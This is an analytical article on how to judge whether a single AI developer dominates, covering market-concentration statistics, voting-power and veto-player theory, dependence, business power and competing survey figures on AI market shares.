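# How to tell whether one AI developer dominates: indicators from markets, the military, rule-making and culture

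## What dominance means and what an indicator has to show

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026, frontier developers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (which many sources still call xAI) in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A developer is dominant when it can act largely without regard to rivals, customers or regulators, though competition law uses narrower definitions. Dominance matters most where governments try to write rules for the industry, because a dominant developer might be able to stop them. An indicator is a measurable quantity or event that someone offers as evidence of dominance. Examples include revenue, benchmark scores, military contracts, lobbying reports and the spread of phrases that chatbots use, but most indicators measure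 something narrower than dominance.

Several groups worry about dominance, for different reasons. Among competition advocates, von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, sees good reasons to think that the market for personal AI agents (programs that shop, book and send email for their user) could soon tip toward monopoly or oligopoly. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, fears this would give a few private companies extraordinary power. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could let the strongest firms absorb their rivals, and critics quoted by Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, expect much the same result from a slowdown. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, are concerned about democratic control,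 and ask why the pace of development is largely decided by companies that governments and militaries may come to depend on. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, describes the most extreme scenario in an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which the executives of a single AI company could come to dominate the United States and eventually the world after their AI pulls far ahead of everyone else's. Hadshar's is the only scenario that requires a single firm. The others are just as possible with three or four, so evidence for them may be only weak evidence that one developer dominates.

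The opposing view is that scale is useful. Training a leading model is expensive, and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, finds some merit in the claim that only large companies have the resources to keep the United States ahead, though he replies that firms sheltered from competition lose their reason to innovate. Large firms can also spread their costs over more customers and charge less. A 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. But the number of companies developing such models rose from 9 to 47 over the same period, so the fall in prices supports the case for competition at least as well as the case for scale. The argument that concentration makes responsibility clearer is harder to dismiss.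 If one company runs a model on its own machines, a regulator knows whom to inspect and fine, whereas a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded and altered has no single operator.

### The layers of the industry

A chatbot's answer depends on a chain of businesses. Chip designers and manufacturers produce the processors. Data-centre operators install and connect them in server racks, as an OECD account of the supply chain explains, and cloud providers sell access to the computing power. Model developers rent or own that power and use it to train models on large datasets. Application companies then package the models into products such as chatbots, coding assistants or search tools.

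One company may work in a single layer or in all of them. Corrigan contrasts Google, which in 2025 ran its own cloud, trained its own models, built applications and controlled distribution through Android and its app store, with Anthropic, which trained models and built applications but relied on outside firms for most of its computing and distribution. Two developers with equal sales can therefore differ greatly in how freely they can act. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each layer and found that the use of frontier models was among the least concentrated parts of the stack, while upstream a single firm performs close to ninety percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips require and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A developer might be far ahead of other developers and still depend on its suppliers.

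Most business customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends text to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back the answer. The developer bills by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawn from the vendors' own pages, lists eight flagship releases that month from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all available only through an API. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received, while Alibaba's Qwen4-Max cost $1.50 and $4.50. Because the developer keeps the model, it can raise the price, retire a version or choose its customers. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology,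 only to organisations it has vetted.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, modify it and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. A smaller company can take such a model and skip the most expensive stage of training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between advanced open-weight models and the best proprietary ones at only several months. This short lag limits how much any one supplier can demand from customers who can accept a model several months behind the best. The limit is weaker for customers who need the best model or lack the staff to run one in-house.

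### Four things that are easy to confuse

People arguing about dominance often conflate being large, having the best model, being hard to replace and being able to block a rule. A developer can meet some of these descriptions without meeting the others.

Size is the easiest indicator to see. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at $81 billion in November 2026 and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, with each company worth around $1.2 trillion. On these figures, both firms are enormous and roughly equal in size. How large they look depends on the comparison, though. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company in the world earns as much as 1 percent of global output.

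Which developer has the best model depends on how the models are judged. Arena is a website where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. For the last full week of November 2026, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google ranked first on Arena's general list and Anthropic ranked first for web-interface coding. No OpenAI model appeared in the general top ten. Yet thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reported a tie at 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, once Anthropic's model was run below its most expensive setting. The margins are also thin. Google's leading model scored 1527 on Arena's general list and Anthropic's best scored 1507. Under the standard Elo formula, a 20-point lead means that voters would prefer Google's answer about 53 percent of the time. Leads are also short. The OECD brief found that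 developers kept a place among the models offering the best quality for their price for only a few months.

A supplier is hard to replace when its customers depend on it, meaning that they would lose a lot, for a long time, if it withdrew. Von Thun argues that models have become interchangeable for most tasks but that agents have not, because an agent that knows its user's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. If he is right, the developer with the fourth-best model could have the customers who would find it hardest to leave. Prices may not reveal this dependence. Akimitsu shows that a rise in the price of a scarce upstream input barely changes the cost of the finished product, because the input is a small share of that cost, and that the main threat is losing the input. Similarly, a hospital or ministry that spends little on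 a model but has built a critical process around it could easily absorb a price rise and still be in serious trouble if it lost access.

The power to block a rule differs from the power to obtain one. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and that the government have authority to block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued the same day for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reported that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first such appeal. The failure of two trillion-dollar companies to quickly get rules they had publicly requested tells us little about whether either could block a rule it disliked, because passing a law takes the agreement of many people, while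 blocking one may take only a single committee chair's refusal. Supporting a rule can also serve a firm's own interests. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that smaller firms cannot.

### The effective veto

A firm has an effective veto if it can kill a rule, force it to be rewritten or keep it from being enforced, when the rule would have stood without that firm's opposition. The last condition matters most, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the opposition.

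Suppose a legislature drafts a bill with a clause requiring every frontier developer to publish its safety-test results before releasing a model. In March one developer, Firm A, writes to the committee to oppose the clause, and in May the committee drops it. This could be because Firm A has an effective veto, but several more ordinary explanations would also fit.

Firm A may have had company. Say the committee gives way whenever at least two of the five largest developers object, and four of them wrote in. Take away Firm A's letter and three remain, so the clause still falls. The industry had a veto and Firm A did not. (The same arithmetic clears each of the other three objectors, which is why it is not enough to test firms one at a time. Formal theories of blocking power deal with this problem.)

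Or the committee may have agreed with Firm A on the merits. If its staff had already concluded that published test results would give attackers a list of weaknesses, the letter changed nothing. The case is harder to judge if the committee learned this argument from the letter and was convinced by it. Without Firm A, the clause would then have stood, so the case passes the bare counterfactual test. But if the same letter from a university laboratory would also have worked, the committee was responding to the argument rather than to Firm A's position, and the episode is poor evidence of dominance.

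The clause may also have been likely to fail before the letter arrived. Perhaps its sponsor lacked the votes in February, or the session was about to end. Dates can help check this if someone recorded how much support the clause had before the letter.

The case for a veto would be persuasive if a majority was on record for the clause, other developers were neutral or in favour, officials' internal notes supported it, and support collapsed only after Firm A threatened to withdraw its services. Even that would be one episode, and a firm that can block rules ought to have done so more than once. Anyone counting Firm A's victories also has to count the rules that passed despite its opposition. If legislators expect Firm A to object, however, they may never draft the clause, and there will be no letter of objection to find. Counting only the clauses that were visibly defeated can therefore understate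 a firm's power. But a missing rule cannot by itself count as proof of a veto, because then no evidence could disprove the claim.

### Size, dependence and influence

Indicators of dominance fall into three classes. Size indicators measure a firm's share of a stated total, such as revenue, users or tokens processed. Dependence indicators show what others would lose if the firm withdrew or changed its terms. Influence indicators show what difference the firm made to a decision, and only they are direct evidence of whether it has an effective veto.

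| Kind of evidence | Class it can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal theory | None; it predicts when one firm's objection is enough | Whether a real case meets the conditions |
| Market statistics | Size | Whether customers could leave |
| Customers' reactions to changes in price or access | Dependence | Whether the developer gained any political concession |
| Government contracts | Size, from their value; dependence, where no substitute exists | Whether officials softened a rule to protect supply |
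| Standards records | Influence over technical rules | Whether the text would have differed without the firm |
| Lobbying and legislative records | Influence, when they include other actors' positions and the timing | What passed in private |
| Surveys, text traces and experiments on culture | Size, as reach; influence over users' words or opinions | Whether that influence ever touches a rule |
| Competition-law findings | Size and dependence | Influence over legislation |
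| Histories of other dominant firms | All three, in hindsight | Whether AI developers resemble those firms |

Even within one class, the answer can depend on what the researcher counts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), for instance, calculates concentration from the number of business relationships between AI companies, but acknowledges that weighting companies by revenue would probably give a higher figure.

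Moving from one class to another requires an argument. Akimitsu cites two from economists. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a state can turn its trading partners' lopsided dependence into political power, and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which then protects its market position. Both arguments give reasons to look for influence where size or dependence is high, but neither proves that it exists there, since a firm may never use its leverage, or may use it and lose.

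## Theories of when one firm can block a rule

The most exact theories of blocking deal with voting bodies. Companies can't vote in a legislature, so explaining how one could stop a law requires other theories, which are less exact and harder to test.

### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Constitutions create some, such as a second chamber, and party politics creates others, such as a small party that a coalition government needs to stay in power. Each veto player has a preferred policy and accepts any proposal closer to that policy than current law is.

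Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10 and current law stands at 2. A chamber that prefers 6 will accept anything between 2 and 10, and a president who prefers 8 will accept anything above 2, so almost any stricter rule can pass. If every bill also needs the agreement of a committee chair who prefers 3, nothing stricter than 4 can pass, because the chair accepts only rules between 2 and 4. If the chair prefers 1, no stricter rule can pass. A chair who prefers 7 changes nothing, because that chair accepts every rule that the chamber and the president both accept.

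Companies have no constitutional power to veto a rule, but a company can block one by winning over a single veto player, meaning a person or body that has that power. If firms block rules this way, each blocked rule should be traceable to a particular chair, chamber or agency, and the same firm should block more rules in countries with many veto players than in countries with few. A firm that stops bills in Washington but not in London may owe its success to the number of veto players in Washington.

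The main difficulty is deciding who counts as a veto player. A US president can veto a bill, but two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. Members of Congress can sometimes get around a hostile committee chair by attaching the text to another bill. If an analyst calls someone a veto player only after seeing them stop a bill, the label doesn't explain why the bill failed.

### Votes and quotas

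Under weighted voting, a member's power to block a rule can be calculated precisely. Suppose four members hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 votes, and a rule needs at least 67 of the 100 votes to pass. This threshold is the quota, and any group that reaches it is a winning coalition. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would fall short of the quota without that member's votes. The sociologist Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, defines a member's power to prevent action as the share of all winning coalitions in which that member is decisive.

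With a quota of 67, there are four winning coalitions: all four members together, and the three trios that include the largest member. The largest member is decisive in all of them, so its power to prevent action is 1, which is a veto. If the quota falls to 60, three more coalitions win: 40 with 25, 40 with 20, and the three smaller members together. The largest member is now decisive in five of the seven, so its power to prevent action falls to 0.71. It is not decisive in the other two because the three smaller members can win without it. In general, a member has a veto when its weight is greater than the total minus the quota. A 40 percent share therefore gives a veto when the quota is 67, because 40 is greater than 33, but not when the quota is 60, because the weight would have to be greater than 40.

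The better-known Banzhaf index, named after the American jurist John Banzhaf, divides the same count of decisive positions by the total for all members. Its absolute version is the probability that a member is decisive if everyone else votes at random.

| Measure for the member with 40 votes | Quota 67 | Quota 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Coleman's power to prevent action | 4/4 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Coleman's power to initiate action | 4/12 = 0.33 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
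| Absolute Banzhaf measure | 4/8 = 0.50 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Banzhaf index (share of all decisive positions) | 4/10 = 0.40 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

Both Banzhaf figures rise when the quota falls to 60, even though the member loses its veto. Leech shows that the absolute measure is a kind of average (the harmonic mean) of Coleman's two powers, so the member's greater ability to get rules passed outweighs its reduced ability to stop them. Coleman's power to prevent action is therefore the better measure for finding an effective veto.

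A small change in share can create or remove a veto when the share is near the blocking threshold. The United States has 16.5 percent of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, and GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* notes that this is enough to block any decision that needs an 85 percent majority. Reusing the formula from the 2010 revision would reportedly reduce that share by about 2.5 percentage points, to 14 percent, and end the veto.

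Several members can also have a veto at once. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can stop a substantive resolution alone, so each scores 1 for the power to prevent action. Coleman found that the council's original structure nearly immobilised it, since only 57 of the 2,048 ways its eleven members could vote yes or no would pass such a resolution. An AI developer with an effective veto therefore does not necessarily dominate the others, because each of them might have one too.

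Coleman's method also applies to the earlier example of a committee that drops a clause whenever at least two of the five largest developers object. It counts all the ways the five could line up. The clause survives in six of them (all five accept it, or any four do). Each firm is decisive in four of those six, meaning that the clause would be dropped if that firm switched to objecting, so each scores 4/6, or 0.67. No firm can block the clause alone, but any two can together, so a trade association can hold a veto that none of its members has.

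Voting theory also separates power from luck. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives the example of Luxembourg, which had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. That vote could never change the result, yet Luxembourg would be on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible combinations of votes. France would be on the winning side in 42 (66 percent), but had only a 31 percent probability of being decisive. Similarly, a firm that gets its way on half of all yes-or-no questions may have no influence. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work is discussed in *power and luck* (2012), defines power as the probability that an actor would get what it wants if other people's preferences changed and everything else stayed the same. A developer whose wishes happen to match the government's is lucky. To show that it is powerful,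 an investigator would need cases in which officials wanted something else.

These measures treat every pattern of votes as equally likely, but in real politics some patterns are more likely than others. Geoffrey Garrett and Tsebelis objected in 1999 that power indices leave out what members want and who sets the agenda. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the measures describe the power a voting rule gives its members before anyone knows their preferences, which is different from the power they actually have. Coleman similarly conceded that his analysis was an input to predictions of behaviour and not a basis for them. A more basic limit for AI developers is that the calculation applies directly only where companies vote, as they do in some standards bodies. Companies have no votes in a legislature, and giving a firm a voting weight equal to its market share would assume the link between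 size and influence that needs proof.

### Dependence

A firm with no vote on a rule may still control something that those voting need. In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. This dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A has the advantage when B depends on A more than A depends on B. For example, a ministry with no tested substitute for one developer's model may depend heavily on that developer while providing only a tiny part of its revenue.

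Hirschman's argument about trading partners, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), rests on the same imbalance. When a large state trades with small ones, the trade is a small part of its own total but a large part of theirs, so a threat to stop it frightens them much more. Akimitsu connects this to later work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that states with jurisdiction over the central points of economic networks can cut adversaries off and gather information from what passes through them. A developer that runs its models on its own machines can similarly close a customer's account and may be able to see what the customer sends.

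If a developer can in effect veto rules because officials depend on it, the officials with the fewest alternatives should concede the most, and they should stop conceding after a substitute becomes available. It would be better to test this by comparing two agencies that face the same developer, one with a working backup and one without, than by comparing two developers.

Hirschman himself objected in 1978 that the weaker side has far more reason to think about the relationship than the stronger side does, so it may work harder to escape than the stronger side works to keep it. Dependence can then push the weaker side to find a second supplier, which ends the dependence. The comparison with trade also tends to hide the fact that a company, unlike a state, is subject to the laws of the government that depends on it. That government can threaten the company with lawsuits, lost contracts or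 compulsory supply.

### Business power without threats

Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) describes how companies can influence rules without making threats. Elected officials need jobs and growth, but in a market economy they cannot order companies to invest. If a rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less for ordinary business reasons, voters blame the government, and officials learn to avoid such rules. On this theory, officials would weaken rules when they fear for investment, even if no company has complained, so lobbying records would show nothing unusual.

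Business has nevertheless lost many important fights. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) describes how Congress passed many environmental, safety and consumer laws from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, often over the opposition of large companies. Lindblom's mechanism also poorly explains how one firm could block a rule. If a developer cancels a data centre because of a rule, a rival may build one, and officials will worry only if most of the industry pulls back or no rival can replace the lost investment.

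Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He argued that managers most often get their way on technical issues that voters ignore, because politicians then have little to gain from opposing them and rely on them for expertise. This advantage shrinks when the public starts paying attention. By this argument, an AI developer should win more often on a definition in a technical annex than on a bill that gets heavy news coverage.

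It is hard to tell whether the lack of attention is what matters. Technical issues get less attention but are also harder to understand, so officials may follow the firm's advice because they have no other expert to ask. Comparing low-attention issues where officials have independent engineers with those where they do not could partly separate the two explanations. Firms also influence how much attention an issue gets, so attention may be a result of their power as well as a limit on it.

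### Users as allies

Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that platform companies also draw power from their users. People build their daily routines around a service and oppose rules that might make it worse or more expensive. Politicians who expect this reaction hesitate to pass such rules even before the company says anything. This could give a single firm an effective veto if its users were numerous and strongly attached to it. The evidence would be large numbers of users contacting legislators, or politicians dropping a proposal because they feared that reaction.

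Uber's experience in New York illustrates both the theory and its weakness. In 2015 the company added an app feature showing the long waits riders could supposedly expect under the mayor's plan to cap ride-hailing cars, and the city shelved the plan. In 2018, with Uber still popular, the city council passed a cap. People can use a service every day and still want the government to regulate it. Culpepper and Thelen accept that the alliance can break when people start thinking about a company as citizens rather than consumers. But this makes their theory difficult to test unless researchers can predict which way people will think. Applying the theory to AI developers raises a further problem, because a user with accounts at three of them has little reason to defend any one.

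### The loop between economic and political power

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a circle in which market power and political power reinforce each other. If a single AI developer follows this pattern, its market position should strengthen first, then its political influence, and the rules it obtains or blocks should then protect it from rivals. Evidence from one point in time that the largest firm also has the most lobbyists would be consistent with the theory, but also with large firms hiring more lobbyists and getting nothing for it.

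Each link in the circle can fail. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that rising concentration may mean efficient firms are winning customers, in which case a large market share is not evidence of unusual profits to spend on politics. Money may also fail to buy influence, and visible influence may turn voters and rivals against the firm. If every link always held, the leading company in each industry would never lose its place, and many have. Zingales's argument is most useful as a list of links to check one at a time, because evidence for one is little evidence for the others.

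### Combining indicators into one score

With so many possible routes to a veto, it is tempting to score each developer on several indicators and combine the scores. The way of combining them can decide the result. Suppose three firms receive scores out of 100 on four indicators:

| Way of combining | Firm X (90, 90, 90, 10) | Firm Y (60, 60, 60, 60) | Firm Z (100, 20, 20, 20) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
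| Mean | 70 | 60 | 40 | X |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 60 | 30 | Y |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | 20 | Y |
| Maximum | 90 | 60 | 100 | Z |

With the mean, X's three high scores make up for its low one. The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product of the four scores, falls below the mean when a firm's scores are uneven, and the minimum counts only a firm's lowest score. Each method ranks the three firms in a different order.

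Whether to use a firm's lowest or highest score depends on what the index is meant to measure. A dominant firm can largely disregard rivals, customers and regulators, so a firm vulnerable to any one of these groups is not dominant. This is a reason to use the lowest score when measuring dominance. But a firm may need to control only one bottleneck to block a rule. If it alone supplies something a government cannot do without, its low scores elsewhere do not matter, and the highest score is the right measure of its veto power. A single index therefore cannot measure both.

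If every indicator contains some random error, the maximum is likely to be a score that the error has pushed up, and adding more indicators makes this worse. The maximum also makes sense only if the top score measures a real bottleneck. A firm could score 100 for website visits even if nobody would be seriously affected by the website closing.

### Two proposed indexes

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to track power among four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It treats power as a relationship between two actors, A and B, and describes A's power over B in six parts. These are A's resources (called bases), A's means of using them, which of B's actions A can affect (the scope), how much A changes the probability of each action (the degree), the cost to A of exerting influence, and the cost to B. The technology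 sector's resources, for example, include money, data, computing power and expertise, and its means include funding research and shaping laws.

The degree comes closest to measuring an effective veto. If a clause has a 70 percent chance of passing without a firm's opposition and a 20 percent chance with it, the firm's opposition lowers the chance by 50 percentage points. But the proposal offers no way to observe both probabilities for the same clause. Kim and colleagues would have a panel of experts choose the indicators over several rounds of anonymous questions (the Delphi method). They have published no scores. They also warn that proxies are imperfect. For example, a count of press releases does not fully measure a company's ability to set the agenda.

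Two of their choices limit what the index could show about a single developer. Their basic design treats the whole technology sector as one group, although they say the final version could split it into individual companies. They also focus on power that one actor actually exercises over another, so the index would tend to miss rules that legislators never draft because they expect an objection, unless a later version adds this kind of power. They call a single absolute measure of an actor's power futile and would instead publish a profile of each actor and a set of numbers for each relationship.

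*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) introduces the AI Pluralism Index, which scores developers on how far the people affected by AI can shape their decisions. The score is the simple mean of four parts: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Coders give credit only for practices they can verify from public documents or outside evaluations. Some of these practices, such as letting customers export their data and offering API access on neutral terms, bear on how much customers depend on a developer.

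In the pilot, with a cutoff of September 2025, OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1, Anthropic 0.20, Google DeepMind between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta about 0.14. These scores average only the indicators for which the coders found evidence, about 40 percent of them for OpenAI and 28 percent for Anthropic. Mushkani recommends also reporting a lower bound that counts every unknown as zero and an upper bound that counts each as one. If the missing evidence were spread evenly over the four parts, OpenAI's true score could be between about 0.13 and 0.73, and Anthropic's between about 0.06 and 0.78, so the pilot does not show which of the two is more open to outside influence.

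For buyers choosing a supplier, Mushkani advises setting a minimum score for each part of the index as well as for the total, so that good documentation cannot make up for having no appeals process. This partly fixes the problem with the mean. The index still does not measure dominance, and a company could raise its score by publishing policies it does not follow. A small laboratory that published nothing would get a very low score under the lower-bound method, even if no customer or government depended on it.

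## Market shares and concentration statistics

Market statistics avoid some of the difficulties of composite scores because each statistic measures developers' shares of one thing, such as dollars or tokens. The results still conflict. By one count, the model market in 2026 was about as concentrated as a market of nine equal firms, and by another it was closer to a market of two or three.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

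The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, an analyst squares every firm's market share in percent and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 30 percent adds 900 points, while three firms with 10 percent each add 300 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI, so a market with an HHI of 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms. Akimitsu notes that Albert Hirschman introduced the measure in 1945, before Orris Herfindahl.

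Suppose the four largest developers have 34, 20, 15 and 13 percent of a market. The squares of these shares are 1,156, 400, 225 and 169, which add up to 1,950. The remaining 18 percent belongs to "others". If that is one firm, it adds 324 points and the index is 2,274. If it is six firms with 3 percent each, they add 54 points and the index is 2,004. Published figures often lump small firms together like this, so readers can calculate only a range for the true index. Akimitsu leaves the combined share out of the sum, which would give 1,950 here and always gives a lower bound.

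The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use the index to screen mergers. Under their 2010 guidelines, a market was moderately concentrated between 1,500 and 2,500 and highly concentrated above 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for high concentration to 1,800. The agencies now presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30 percent of the market. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson kept the 2023 guidelines in force in February 2025, and Akimitsu still treated them as current in August 2026.

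A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the firms with 15 and 13 percent merged, the index would rise by 390 points and the agencies would presume harm. They would not presume harm if the largest firm grew from 34 to 50 percent by winning customers, because the guidelines cover only mergers.

The index also does not show whether one firm stands out. Five firms with 20 percent each score 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated, while one firm with 40 percent and twenty rivals with 3 percent each score 1,780, which falls below that threshold. The second market is more of a concern when looking for a single dominant developer, so the index should be read alongside each firm's share.

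### Counts of the model market

In August 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed its financial figures, so analysts had to rely on partial records held by other companies. Akimitsu used token counts from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates each company's share of the market for running language models. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the expense-management company Ramp gives the percentage of its business customers that pay each developer. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports spending estimates by Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025)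 counts downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

| What is counted | Population | Date | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (Akimitsu) | OpenRouter users | 20 July 2026 | Largest supplier 19%, no other above 16% | At least 1,149 |
| Estimated market share (Du) | Sales of model use; method unclear | Early 2026 | OpenAI 34%, DeepSeek 13% | 2,086 |
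| Paying businesses (Ramp) | US businesses on Ramp | August 2026 | Anthropic 43.8%, OpenAI 39.8% | None, because customers overlap |
| Spending on model APIs (Menlo, in Rojas) | US enterprises | 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | About 4,070 to 4,090 |
| Spending on coding tools (Menlo, in Rojas) | US enterprises | 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI 70% together | At least 2,450 |
| Downloads (Longpre and colleagues) | Models under a year old on Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | lmstudio-community 16.4%, DeepSeek 9.6% | About 460 to 570 |

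Akimitsu and Du published their own index values. The values for spending and downloads are calculated from the published shares, and are given as ranges where the remaining share could be split among the unlisted firms in different ways.

### Why the counts disagree

OpenRouter's users are not typical customers. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its selection of models and its user base are limited and its figures are skewed toward models that have no API elsewhere. The data also exclude direct purchases, such as a bank buying from OpenAI. The distortion may be large. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. A month later, only 3.6 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for any routing platform of this kind, and some of those were probably using it to reach closed models.

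Token counts also don't reflect price. Suppose all the Chinese tokens on OpenRouter were output from Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, at $4.50 per million, and all the American ones were output from Anthropic's or OpenAI's flagship, at $40. American developers had 33 percent of the tokens, but they would have received about 82 percent of the money.

Du reports the largest change over time, with OpenAI's share falling from 65 percent in early 2023 to 34 percent in early 2026 and the HHI from 4,558 to 2,086. But Du had no sales data. The dataset contains list prices for 318 models, 62 historical prices, and records of how companies trained their models. Du acknowledges estimating market shares from a proxy but does not name it, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI lost customers or the proxy measures something else, such as the number of models on offer.

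Du also calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated" and concludes that the market is correcting itself, which would make antitrust action less urgent. That label fits the 2010 guidelines, but under the 2023 guidelines the market was highly concentrated at every date in Du's series.

Ramp has better data on a narrower question, which is how many US businesses pay each AI developer. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) describes a sample of more than 70,000 US businesses whose card payments and bills pass through the company. The percentages of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 83.6, but Ramp's October update (2026) put the share paying for any AI at 56.8 percent, so more than a quarter of businesses must have been paying both. Because the percentages overlap, squaring and adding them would not give a meaningful Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI).

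The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out that the adoption figures show whether a company pays a developer but not how much. This matters because spending is uneven. In data Ramp published in June, the median firm spent $11.38 per employee per month on AI and the top 1 percent spent about $7,450, yet each firm counts as one customer. Ramp believes the top 1 percent provides the vast majority of the model companies' revenue from businesses, so a developer could easily have the most customers without having the most sales.

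The sample is also unusual. According to Kitson, it contains many technology firms and leaves out large corporations that use other expense systems, such as American Express. In March 2026, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put the share of US businesses paying for AI at 50.4 percent, compared with a government estimate of 18.9 percent. Counting payments probably also understates Google's share, since a company can use Google's models through an ordinary subscription to its office software.

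Menlo's estimates show much more concentration. Rojas reports that the estimates combine a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, who oversee more than $4 billion in AI spending, with the firm's own market analysis. Anthropic's share of API spending rose from 40 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026, OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31 percent, and Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. These shares imply that the HHI rose from between 2,770 and 2,914 to more than 4,000 in a year. Du's series, which ends in early 2026, showed concentration falling.

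In coding, the largest category, Menlo estimated that enterprises spent $34.0 billion, of which $24.0 billion went to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Rojas writes that one of the two has pulled far ahead but gives no separate figures. The index depends heavily on the split, since two shares of 35 percent would contribute 2,450 points, while shares of 55 and 15 percent would contribute 3,250. Most of the remaining money went to independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition. Cursor has built its product partly on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of the money counted as going to independent companies ends up with those two developers.

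Menlo has a financial interest in these results. It led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and took part in the next, according to *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share* (Gülen, 2025). The venture-capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, reported a survey of technology chiefs from around the end of 2025 in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. That survey put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 percent, roughly double Menlo's figure for that year. Each investor found its own company in front, which is a good reason not to rest a claim of dominance on either survey alone. This does not show that either investor adjusted its figures. They asked different people, and a survey that includes chatbot subscriptions would favour OpenAI more than one limited to APIs.

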